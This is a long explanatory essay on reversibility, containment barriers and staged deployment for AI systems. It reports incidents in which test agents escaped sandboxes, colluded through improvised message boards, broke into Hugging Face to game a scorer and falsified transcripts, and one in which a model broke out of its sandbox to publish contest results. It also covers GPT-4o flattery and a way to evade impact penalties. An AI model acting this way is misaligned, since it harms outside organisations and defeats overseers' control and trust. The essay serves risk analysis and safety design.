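| Act now, with no way to stop | 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = 5 |
| Wait, learn which it will be, and act only if the news is good | ½ × 20 = 10 |
| Act now, with the power to stop before the later loss | 10 + ½ × 20 = 20 |

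A planner who looks only at averages will miss the value of waiting. The later result averages −5, so he concludes that he would never start the project later and that waiting is worth 0. Acting is worth 5, so he acts. But the chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 0 to 10, an increase that Arrow and Fisher called the quasi-option value. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a tax that such a planner should charge against acting. Here the tax lowers the value of acting from 5 to −5, so he waits. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) proves that the quasi-option value is never negative. Someone who learns more before choosing can always make the choice he would have made anyway.

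In this example, being able to stop is worth more than being able to wait, because the planner also collects the first 10. In practice, undoing is less complete. If stopping causes some loss of its own and fails to prevent part of the original loss, and these add up to c, acting is worth 20 − c/2, which is still better than waiting as long as c is below 20. A planner who notices the problem only after two-thirds of the loss has happened would have done just as well by waiting.

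The ability to stop may also fail. Suppose the possible loss is 1,000,000 instead of 30. Waiting is still worth 10, and acting is still worth 20 if stopping always works. But if stopping fails with probability q, acting is worth 20 − 500,000q, so it beats waiting only if q is below one in 50,000. Worse failures require a more reliable way to undo them, and few people could show that an untested method is reliable enough.

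Waiting helps only if it brings information. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If the planner in the example could learn only by acting, waiting would be worth 0 and even the irreversible project would be better. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, finds that the case for caution can disappear in this way, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

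Fisher and Hanemann accept this but think it is uncommon when the uncertainty is about environmental harm. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann add that it matters how much of a project one has to carry out to learn. If a tenth of the project revealed the answer, starting with that tenth would be worth 1 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 3 = 9.5, almost as much as learning by waiting.

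AI developers can find out whether a model can write a computer virus before releasing the model, but they can't fully learn how millions of people will use it until those people have it. A developer who says that only release can answer a question may be right, but has to show why for that particular question.

Waiting also has drawbacks, some of which can be irreversible. It postpones benefits and can permanently close off an opportunity, and a company that waits may lose its position to a less careful competitor. Arrow and Fisher themselves said that an irreversible action can still be worth taking even after people count the lost flexibility against it.

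When a project can be of any size, the prospect of learning more does not always favour a smaller commitment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours one in more cases than economists had recognized, but not when people are very unwilling to trade present benefits for later ones. In an experiment on investment choices, people chose more flexible positions when they expected to learn more (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996, *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*).

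### Collingridge's advice

David Collingridge, who described the dilemma of control, doubted that people could learn what harm a new technology does while it was still easy to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he assumed people would make mistakes and advised them to choose technologies that let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply.

According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), later writers often reduce Collingridge's advice to watching for errors, which was only part of it. He also wanted societies to keep several options open so that they never relied on one. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken, and recommended options with low fixed costs when the control cost is unknown. He listed signs of an inflexible technology, such as long lead times,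 large units, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power and the space shuttle.

He also described how a commitment can seem to justify itself. An electricity supplier expects demand to grow and builds plenty of power stations. Consumers then use more electricity because supply is plentiful, which makes the forecast look correct.

AI only partly fits this advice. A developer can replace a model it hosts overnight, at little cost. But the industry that trains such models shows every warning sign on Collingridge's list, including data centres with few other uses. Collingridge also thought competition made technologies harder to redirect, because rivals try to get ahead on the same path instead of looking for a different one.

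Later experience has been better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, may emit a pollutant that chemists have understood for decades, so regulators know early what to control, though they usually act late and then catch up. The article counts this as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. It also lists risks that are harder to manage, including those with newly discovered causes, those that depend heavily on how people respond, and those from broad and poorly defined capabilities. Advanced AI seems to belong in all three groups.

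Genus and Stirling admire Collingridge but think he left out much of the politics. He wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, yet he did not explain how to decide who they are or how they could influence powerful companies and governments. Genus and Stirling also see a conflict between his preference for small steps and problems such as climate change, which call for large, urgent changes.

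A decision can be easy to reverse for the people who made it and hard for the people it harmed, as with the regulators who approved leptophos and the workers it injured. A company that counts only its own control cost will overestimate how reversible its decisions are.

### Measuring what an agent gives up

Some AI researchers have tried to build a preference for reversible actions into the agent itself, by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it closes off possibilities. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues measure how many states of the world the agent can still reach. They write R(x, s) for how easily it can get from state x to state s. This is 0 if it can't get there at all, and otherwise γⁿ, where n is the number of steps and γ is slightly below 1, so that a slower route counts for less. The penalty for being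 in state x is

(1/N) × the sum, over all N states s, of max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0).

Here b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty counts only losses.

Suppose a robot is in a room with five places to stand and two vases that it can break but not mend. Each vase is whole or broken, so there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, and at first the robot can reach all of them. If we ignore the small effect of γ, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase, which leaves 10 reachable states, and 0.75 for breaking both, which leaves 5. A simpler rule would penalize the robot only for being unable to return to its starting state. Breaking the first vase would then incur the full penalty and breaking the second would add nothing, so the robot would have no reason to avoid breaking the second.

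The choice of baseline can make the robot behave badly. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has an incentive to prevent changes that other people want. In one test case, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the robot takes the sushi away because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the robot may earn a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt and then put it back to be smashed, because it would have been smashed if the robot had done nothing.

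Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. But for a car in the middle of a bend, doing nothing means leaving the road, so the measure takes a crash as the normal outcome.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look at goals instead of states. They give the agent a set of extra goals and ask how well it could pursue each one after an action, compared with after doing nothing. The penalty is proportional to the sum, over these goals, of

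|Q(action) − Q(nothing)|,

where Q is the best total reward the agent could expect on that goal. If breaking a vase lowers Q on one goal from 10 to 4, that goal adds 6. Taking a master key that raises it from 10 to 15 adds 5, because gains count as well as losses. The measure therefore discourages an agent from gaining power as well as from destroying things. In a later test in a more complex simulated world, a single randomly generated extra goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects while still doing its task.

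The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong found that an agent could get around this by building a second agent to carry out its wishes while keeping its own abilities almost unchanged, which would keep the penalty low. Both measures also depend on what the *agent* can still do, so a change counts as reversible if the agent could undo it, even if it never would and nobody else can. No one can list all the states that matter in the real world, so these measures have mostly been confined to small simulations.

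### Undo for AI agents

Engineers who build agents for practical use have the more modest aim of recording what an agent changes and being able to undo it. *GoEX* (2024), by Patil and colleagues, proposes that people judge an agent's work after it acts instead of approving every step beforehand, because judging a result is often easier than reading the code that will produce it. This makes sense only if they can undo the result or have limited the possible damage in advance.

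STRATUS, a system that Chen and colleagues described in 2025, uses undo to repair faults in cloud computing services. Its agents try a set of commands and check whether the service is worse than before. If it is, they reverse the commands and try something else. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. It also differs from those agents in other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to undo, but the result suggests that reversibility can make an agent more useful as well as safer. The method relies on being able to reverse every command dependably.

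An agent's file changes can be made reversible without slowing it much. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a prototype that copies the state of the files before an agent acts. The prototype restored the files after every failure in its tests and added about 14.5 percent, or 1.8 seconds, to the time each operation took. But files are among the easiest things to restore, and even file backups can be incomplete. When Anthropic introduced checkpoints in its coding tool Claude Code in 2025, they could restore files that the model had edited but could not undo changes made by commands it ran, which can include deleting a whole folder.

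An operator controls its own files but loses control of an email or a payment once it is sent. A designer can sometimes arrange a compensating action, such as a refund, although a refund does not undo a missed rent payment caused by the mistaken charge. A designer can also delay the action, as Gmail's "Undo Send" does by holding each message for up to thirty seconds, after which it cannot be recalled. Delays could make many irreversible actions reversible for a while, but the delay has to be longer than the detection lag, and people often want an agent because it is fast.

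### When detection and undo cannot be enough

Some harms cannot be undone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an organization can keep such harms within a strict limit only by preventing them. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, use the example of AI agents that can move money, but they say the reasoning applies equally to an agent that can delete software.

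Their model has three kinds of control. Review is a detective control, which identifies a harmful action while it is happening or afterward. Reversibility undoes harm or reduces its extent. Prevention makes the action impossible, for instance by withholding permission for a certain kind of transfer. The organization sets a limit on its average loss in the worst 1 percent of sessions.

Suppose a catastrophic action happens in a fraction p of sessions and always costs at least θ. If p is below 1 percent, all the catastrophes fit within the worst 1 percent of sessions, so the average loss there is at least

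θ × p / 0.01.

If p is higher, the average is at least θ. If θ exceeds the limit and the organization prevents nothing, no amount of reviewing or undoing will bring the loss within the limit.

In their illustration, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59 percent. The average loss in the worst sessions is then at least about $29,700, well above the $2,500 limit. The simulated average was about $148,000, because most catastrophic transfers were well above the minimum. The cheapest way to meet all the limits was to make about 99 percent of the catastrophic actions impossible, even though prevention was the most expensive control per unit. They chose all these numbers to show how the model works and did not estimate them from real systems.

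The theorem assumes that:

- the total harm is a sum of parts, each of which the controls reduce by a predictable factor;
- more review and more reversibility can reduce recoverable harm towards zero;
- neither has any effect on catastrophic harm, which only prevention can reduce;
- the organization judges its losses by the average in the worst cases, under the most damaging of a finite list of attack scenarios.

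The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that neither review nor undo can reduce catastrophic harm. It follows directly that this harm remains after they have removed everything else. The part about undo is true by definition, because the harm is irreversible. The part about review is a claim about how a particular system works, and it may be false. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, and add that if review blocks a catastrophic action with probability q, the lower limit on the loss is multiplied by 1 − q.

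With their numbers, a review that blocked nine out of ten catastrophic actions would still leave an average loss of about $14,800, nearly six times the limit. To meet the limit, it would have to block about 98 percent, which is demanding but not impossible, especially if every large payment is delayed by a day. The theorem is therefore best read as a test for designers. If an action would do intolerable, irreversible harm, they have to show either that something will almost certainly stop it in time or that the agent cannot take it.

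The test is harder to pass when an agent runs many sessions. In a simulation where review could block irreversible actions, the lowest rate review achieved was about 6.6 catastrophes per 10,000 sessions. At that rate, an agent that ran a million sessions a year would cause about 660 catastrophes a year.

Prevention also makes an agent less useful, because an agent that cannot make payments cannot pay the bills. Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending irreversible actions through a separate channel that needs its own authorization and does not rely on an AI agent. This takes the decision away from the agent, but if a tired employee authorizes everything, the organization is relying on review again.

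### When the error destroys the means of repair

Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976. Nobody could go and fix it, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. By 1982 its battery was wearing out, and on 11 November they sent an update to make the battery last longer. As *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recounts, the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that would have corrected the mistake. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact.

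The lander's operators noticed this failure and had a good idea of its cause. If the update had damaged almost anything other than the radio link, they could have sent another to fix it. Yudkowsky concludes that the underlying problem was still that the lander was out of reach, even with a radio link. The operators could use the link to fix only errors that left it working.

The mechanism was still worth having despite those limits. NASA had planned for the lander to work for ninety days, and it worked for six years. Engineers can also make the means of repair harder to destroy. Many phones keep the old version of their software in a separate part of memory while they install a new one, and return to it automatically if the new version fails to start. A similar arrangement on Viking might have restored the antenna software without any message from Earth.

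On Earth, people can often go to the machine when remote repair fails. In October 2021 a faulty command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet and disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to fix the problem. The company sent people to the data centres and restored its services after about six hours.

An AI system can threaten its own means of repair in several ways. If an agent has permission to delete both a database and its backups, one mistaken command can remove both. If operators ask the system whether a restore is possible, as Lemkin did, they are relying on the system that has just failed. An agent might also damage the means of correction because correction would interfere with its task. It would then look for the weak points that the Viking update hit by accident. Operators can protect themselves by keeping an old version, a separate way to restore it and their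 own ability to manage without the system, all where the agent cannot change them. It becomes harder to be sure that any such place exists as agents become more capable.

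## Containment: limiting how far a failure spreads

Containment barriers limit the loss from a failure because a system can damage only what it can reach. If an agent runs on an isolated computer that holds a copy of one company's files, the worst it can do is ruin or misuse that copy, and the company can know this without predicting what the agent will get wrong. For the same reason, a spare copy of a system is safe from a faulty agent only if the agent cannot reach it.

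Containment limits the loss only while the barrier holds. Suppose everything inside a barrier is worth $1 million, everything the agent could destroy outside it is worth $10 billion, and the barrier has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the agent destroys whatever it can reach, the expected loss is 0.999 × $1 million + 0.001 × $10 billion, or about $11 million. Roughly $10 million of that comes from the small chance that the barrier fails.

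### Weakened bacteria and a reactor building

In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to hold off on some recombinant DNA experiments, for fear of creating a new disease. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could go ahead behind barriers matched to its estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned that agreement into detailed rules in 1976.

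The rules combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice at an open bench to sealed cabinets in a laboratory with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment relied on bacteria that could hardly survive outside laboratory conditions. For one grade, NIH allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to do so. The two barriers were unlikely to fail for the same reason, because a technician who carelessly spilled a dish would not make the bacteria any hardier.

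NIH began to relax the rules in the late 1970s and had dropped most of them by the early 1980s. Morone and Woodhouse report that by then researchers had done thousands of experiments without any known harm to health, and that the burden of proof had shifted to the critics.

A record of harmless experiments behind barriers is limited evidence that the experiments would be safe without them. If 3,000 experiments pass without harm, an observer can be 95 percent confident only that the risk is below about one in a thousand per experiment, and the barriers may be the reason no harm occurred. NIH scientists therefore tested the hazard directly by putting the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The modified bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. This was a better reason to lower a barrier, because the experiment tested what would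 happen if the barrier failed. But experience with sealed dishes could not establish whether modified microbes could be safely released into the environment to eat oil spills.

On 28 March 1979, about half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted inside a building of steel-lined concrete. Some hours later, hydrogen burned inside the building and raised the pressure to nearly half of what it was designed to withstand. The building held, which is a large part of why people nearby received so little radiation. Some radioactive gas and water still got out, mostly through pipes to the building next door.

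Engineers had not designed the containment building to hold a molten core. In the mid-1960s, American regulators had realized that a full meltdown in one of the larger reactors then on order might break through the building around it, so the barrier could fail because of the accident it was meant to contain. Regulators responded by relying more on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. At Three Mile Island, the operators misread their instruments and turned the emergency cooling down. They got water back onto the core before it melted through the steel vessel, so nobody found out whether the building would have survived that too.

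### Barriers around an AI system

Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where an agent can run programs without affecting other machines. They can also narrow the agent's permissions so that, for example, it can read a customer's record but not change it. A third preventive control, network limits, determines which other machines the agent can contact, if any.

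Monitoring detects failures, but it limits the damage only if somebody acts on what it finds. A barrier that only slows an agent down can be enough to contain a failure if the delay is longer than the total time needed to detect the failure and for people to respond.

An agent is seldom much use without access to software, data and sometimes other agents, so developers leave guarded openings in its containment. Like the pipes at Three Mile Island, these openings are there for good reasons, but a failure can spread through them even when the rest of the containment holds.

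### When three layers are worth only one

Since any barrier can fail, developers use several. How much this helps depends on whether the barriers fail independently. If an agent has to get past three barriers to do harm, and each fails 10 percent of the time, all three will fail at once 0.1 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10 percent of the time if they tend to fail together.

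| How the layers fail | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% |
| A single cause defeats all three 2% of the time, and otherwise they fail independently | About 2% |
| Always together | 10% |

The first figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. In the last row, the second and third layers add nothing. The middle row is probably closest to real life, and its total risk is about twenty times the figure for independent layers. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the total risk at about 2 percent, so the developer would do better to find the common cause.

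Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for common causes of failure among alignment techniques. These techniques are layers inside the system because they are meant to make an AI behave well, whereas a sandbox limits what it can do if it behaves badly. Dung and Mai judged which of seven conditions, such as AIs colluding with one another or learning early in training to deceive their developers, might defeat each of seven techniques.

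Three of the seven alignment techniques fit easily into the way companies already train AI, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. The first trains an AI on feedback from people, the second trains it on feedback from another AI, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. Six of the seven techniques could fail if an AI draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses would be expensive or would produce less capable systems, so companies have little incentive to use them.

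AI debate and representation engineering look like a better pairing. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside an AI that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that the two mostly fail under different conditions, but nobody has shown that debate works in the most capable systems.

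Their grid records careful guesses rather than measurements, and they call it exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness could fail under the same condition, but they don't necessarily always fail together. Even so, their practical advice to combine techniques with different weaknesses still holds. If a developer has one safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time, adding a second that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk at 1 percent, while adding one that fails 20 percent of the time, but independently, cuts it to 0.2 percent.

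### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from one another, but they found ways to communicate and to get online.

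Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

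The agents were trying to pass their tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew whose agents they were, and later concluded that they had come to steal the answers. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not switched on the check they were trying to get around, and many of them already had an answer that would have passed.

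OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator access to one connected group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took production credentials. Damage to customers was small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or published software. It closed the routes they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

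Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after the break-in began. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the first break-in. It found out because the agents had meanwhile attacked its research systems, where they set off an alarm on 19 July. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator access on several groups of machines, so even Hugging Face's two days left them plenty of time to do harm.

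Another safeguard hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' misuse filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to a model it could run itself.

### Why the layers failed together

OpenAI had several chances to notice sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm and responders traced it to the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes weeks of failures to act. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from the first sighting to grasp what was happening.

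On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a service they depended on, OpenAI found signs that the agents had taken control of it. Engineers rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route, and they soon had a new message board. The people in charge of the repair did not know how important the first board had been, so they fixed the damage without understanding its cause.

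The service supplied software to all the agents and could contact the internet, which the agents could not. The barrier between the agents and the internet and the barrier between one agent and another therefore both depended on the service. They looked like two separate layers, but a single flaw in the service could defeat both.

Other layers of protection were also missing. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, which was a reasonable aim. But the Asilomar rules required stronger barriers for more dangerous work, and OpenAI did not strengthen the containment to make up for the missing safeguards. It also had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted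 the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, and the people who received the alarm of 27 June had let the test continue.

The agents' own scruples were another layer of containment, but a weak one. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. But METR found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack soon joined it. Many realized the attack was outside their task. Agents built on the same model tend to have the same weaknesses, and these agents also persuaded one another. One hesitated to run unauthorized code but ran it because another agent had written "GO".

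The number of agents also made a breach more likely. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent. Because the agents shared what they learned, one agent's success could also help the rest.

Monitoring can also fail along with the system it monitors if the agents can change the records. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, and all of them appear to be small tests of whether the agents could falsify the record. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors and graders use. These statements are hard to reconcile from the outside. Both organizations found that the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but saw little or no sign that they were trying to deceive people.

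### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic responded by searching its own records of hacking tests. It found that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest case dated from April, and that Anthropic began the search on 23 July and suspended all such tests the same day. It had found all three incidents by 24 July and told the victims on 27 July.

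The earliest breach took about three months to detect. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything themselves, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*.

Failures this rare are easy to miss. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the incidents occurred in 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Reading a thousand runs at random would have given about a 4 percent chance of finding an incident. Anthropic had to know what to look for and search every run, and it did so only after a competitor's public failure.

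These cases stemmed from configuration errors in outside contractors' test environments, so the barrier had been missing from the start. Anthropic said it would handle the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. This is sensible because an agent's developer usually knows better than a contractor what the agent might do with a connection.

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters against misuse. AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organizations in 10 of its 122 tests. It counted 19 such actions, including the attempt to slip malicious code into a stranger's software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

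None of these attempts succeeded. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI as saying it knows of no real-world harm. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it, much faster than either company. But the activity lasted until 28 July, so AISI may have taken up to three days to discover it.

Other cases almost certainly exist. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Otherwise, the public record will mostly contain failures that a company happened to notice and chose to publish.

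### Small failures and bounded failures

These failures were small, in that the victims and the developers could all carry on. But a failure is bounded only if people know that its worst possible harm is small. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have correctly stated the worst case in advance. OpenAI did not know that its agents could reach Hugging Face, and Anthropic believed that its tests had no connection to the outside world until it learned otherwise months later.

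The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have gone much further with the access they already had. They changed one of the company's private code repositories and proposed merging the change, but nobody merged it and it never reached the live service. These agents were focused on a test score. Agents with a different aim might have tried to tamper with software that many other people download.

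Some of what stopped the agents looks like luck. Early on 12 July a large share of their runs ended at the same moment, including those of every main coordinator METR had identified, and activity fell sharply. METR does not know why. Hugging Face's defences stopped the remaining activity the next day. In AISI's case, the agents failed at what they tried to do. The main limits on the damage were the agents' aims, the unexplained stop, the agents' lack of success and other people's security. The organizations running the tests had designed none of these to limit damage.

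The same events give some hope to people who expect AI to become safe by trial and error. The failures hurt nobody physically, the companies published a great deal about them, and one disclosure led a competitor to uncover incidents it had missed. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot", which is what trial and error needs, and it did lead to changes. Developers survived what agents did by accident in 2026, but that doesn't show they would survive the same lapse with more capable agents, because nothing in the lapse itself kept the damage small.

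### Whether the repairs held

OpenAI's second round of repairs was much more extensive than the one in early July. The company stopped its hacking tests, shut down the research model and removed the shared software service from the affected environment. It began running risky code in more strongly isolated machines, behind two separate layers of network limits, so that a single failure should no longer open a path to the internet. It also began using its own models to look for weaknesses continually, because a nearby change can open a gap in a barrier that was previously sound.

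The company also addressed the human part of the failure. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a severe alert goes out and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Under that rule, the alarm of 27 June would have required a pause unless staff could show it was false. Thirty minutes is also short compared with the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face.

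Some of the easiest repairs may matter most. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that accompany its public products, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more. OpenAI is also training models to stop and report when a task seems impossible. Both measures make agents less likely to attack the barriers, which the early July repair did not do. But both depend on the model's behaviour, so they could fail together if a new model learned to ignore them.

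OpenAI was still making these repairs when it described them on 26 August. It was slowly resuming some research under the new controls, while other work waited for further upgrades. The company had thought the early July repair was good enough to resume testing, but agents got around it the next day. It won't know whether the new barriers are better until large numbers of equally persistent agents have worked behind them.

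## Staged deployment: widening use in steps

A developer who is unsure of a new barrier or model can use staged deployment to try it on a small scale before relying on it widely.

### How to run a stage

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. It could:

1. choose a small exposure, by letting the agent serve 50 customers a day and refund at most $20 to each;
2. state the gate, the condition for moving to the next stage, such as 1,000 refunds with no more than ten mistakes;
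3. monitor the agent, with staff checking every refund within two days;
4. stop the agent if it crosses a limit, for instance by paying someone who bought nothing;
5. widen its use if it meets the gate, and repeat.

If the payment system enforces the $20 refund limit, the shop can lose at most $2,000 before staff stop the agent (50 customers a day × $20 each × 2 days). The shop can calculate this without knowing how the agent will fail. In general, the maximum loss is the number of cases a day times the largest loss per case times the detection lag in days. Increases in these factors multiply, so if the agent served 5,000 customers a day and could refund $200 to each, the shop could lose $2 million in the same two days.

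The shop should write the gate down beforehand, because staff who have spent months on the agent will be tempted to explain away an eleventh mistake.

There are at least four things a developer can widen in steps:

| What the developer limits | An early stage | A later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A few employees | The public |
| Permissions | The agent drafts refunds for staff to approve | The agent pays them |
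| Stakes | Refunds of up to $20 | Refunds of up to $2,000 |
| Duration | Ten minutes of work between checks | Several days of work between checks |

Widening one of these at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a new failure. But the shop also has to test the combinations it will use. An agent that behaves well with full permissions for ten minutes, and with no permissions for a day, may still go wrong with full permissions for a day.

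### What a stage without failures proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, an observer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

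Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the agent fails less than about 1 percent of the time. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million such trials. The true rate could be far lower than these limits, or even zero, but the trials alone can't show that.

The same formula helps a developer decide how far to widen. If the next stage has ten times as many trials, the expected number of failures could be as high as 10n × 3/n = 30, whatever n was. If it has twice as many, the expected number could be as high as 6. Widening tenfold after a clean stage is sensible if the developer could bear thirty failures of the worst plausible kind. If even one such failure would be intolerable, a long clean record may not justify the next step.

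This assumes that the developer notices every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. Even with perfect monitoring, a stage must be very long to reveal rare failures. Anthropic's models breached outside systems in about one of every 23,500 hacking runs that the company reviewed, so a stage would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of including such a breach.

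The trials also have to resemble the wider use that follows. Real use has an advantage here over a laboratory test, which a model may recognize as a test. But developers often choose trusted people as their first users, and 300 trusted users can reveal almost nothing about what criminals will do with the system later.

### When staging keeps losses small

A small initial release limits the damage only if the damage grows with the size of the release. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program from a single computer at MIT. It spread to an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. An AI that could help someone make a contagious disease would pose the same problem. Giving it to fewer people makes an outbreak less likely but not smaller.

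To be caught in a stage, a failure also has to appear before the stage ends. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. Some of these women's daughters developed a rare cancer, usually in their teens or twenties. A trial that followed every mother until she gave birth would have missed the cancer.

Sometimes a failure shows up during a limited release but looks like success. Before OpenAI launched the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, it tried the update on a small share of them, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the trial results, which measured how much people liked the answers but not whether flattery was the reason.

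Finally, the developer must be able to withdraw both the system and whatever it has produced. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest rules, which asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its training method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The method was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either.

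### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

Staged release became a public issue in AI in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

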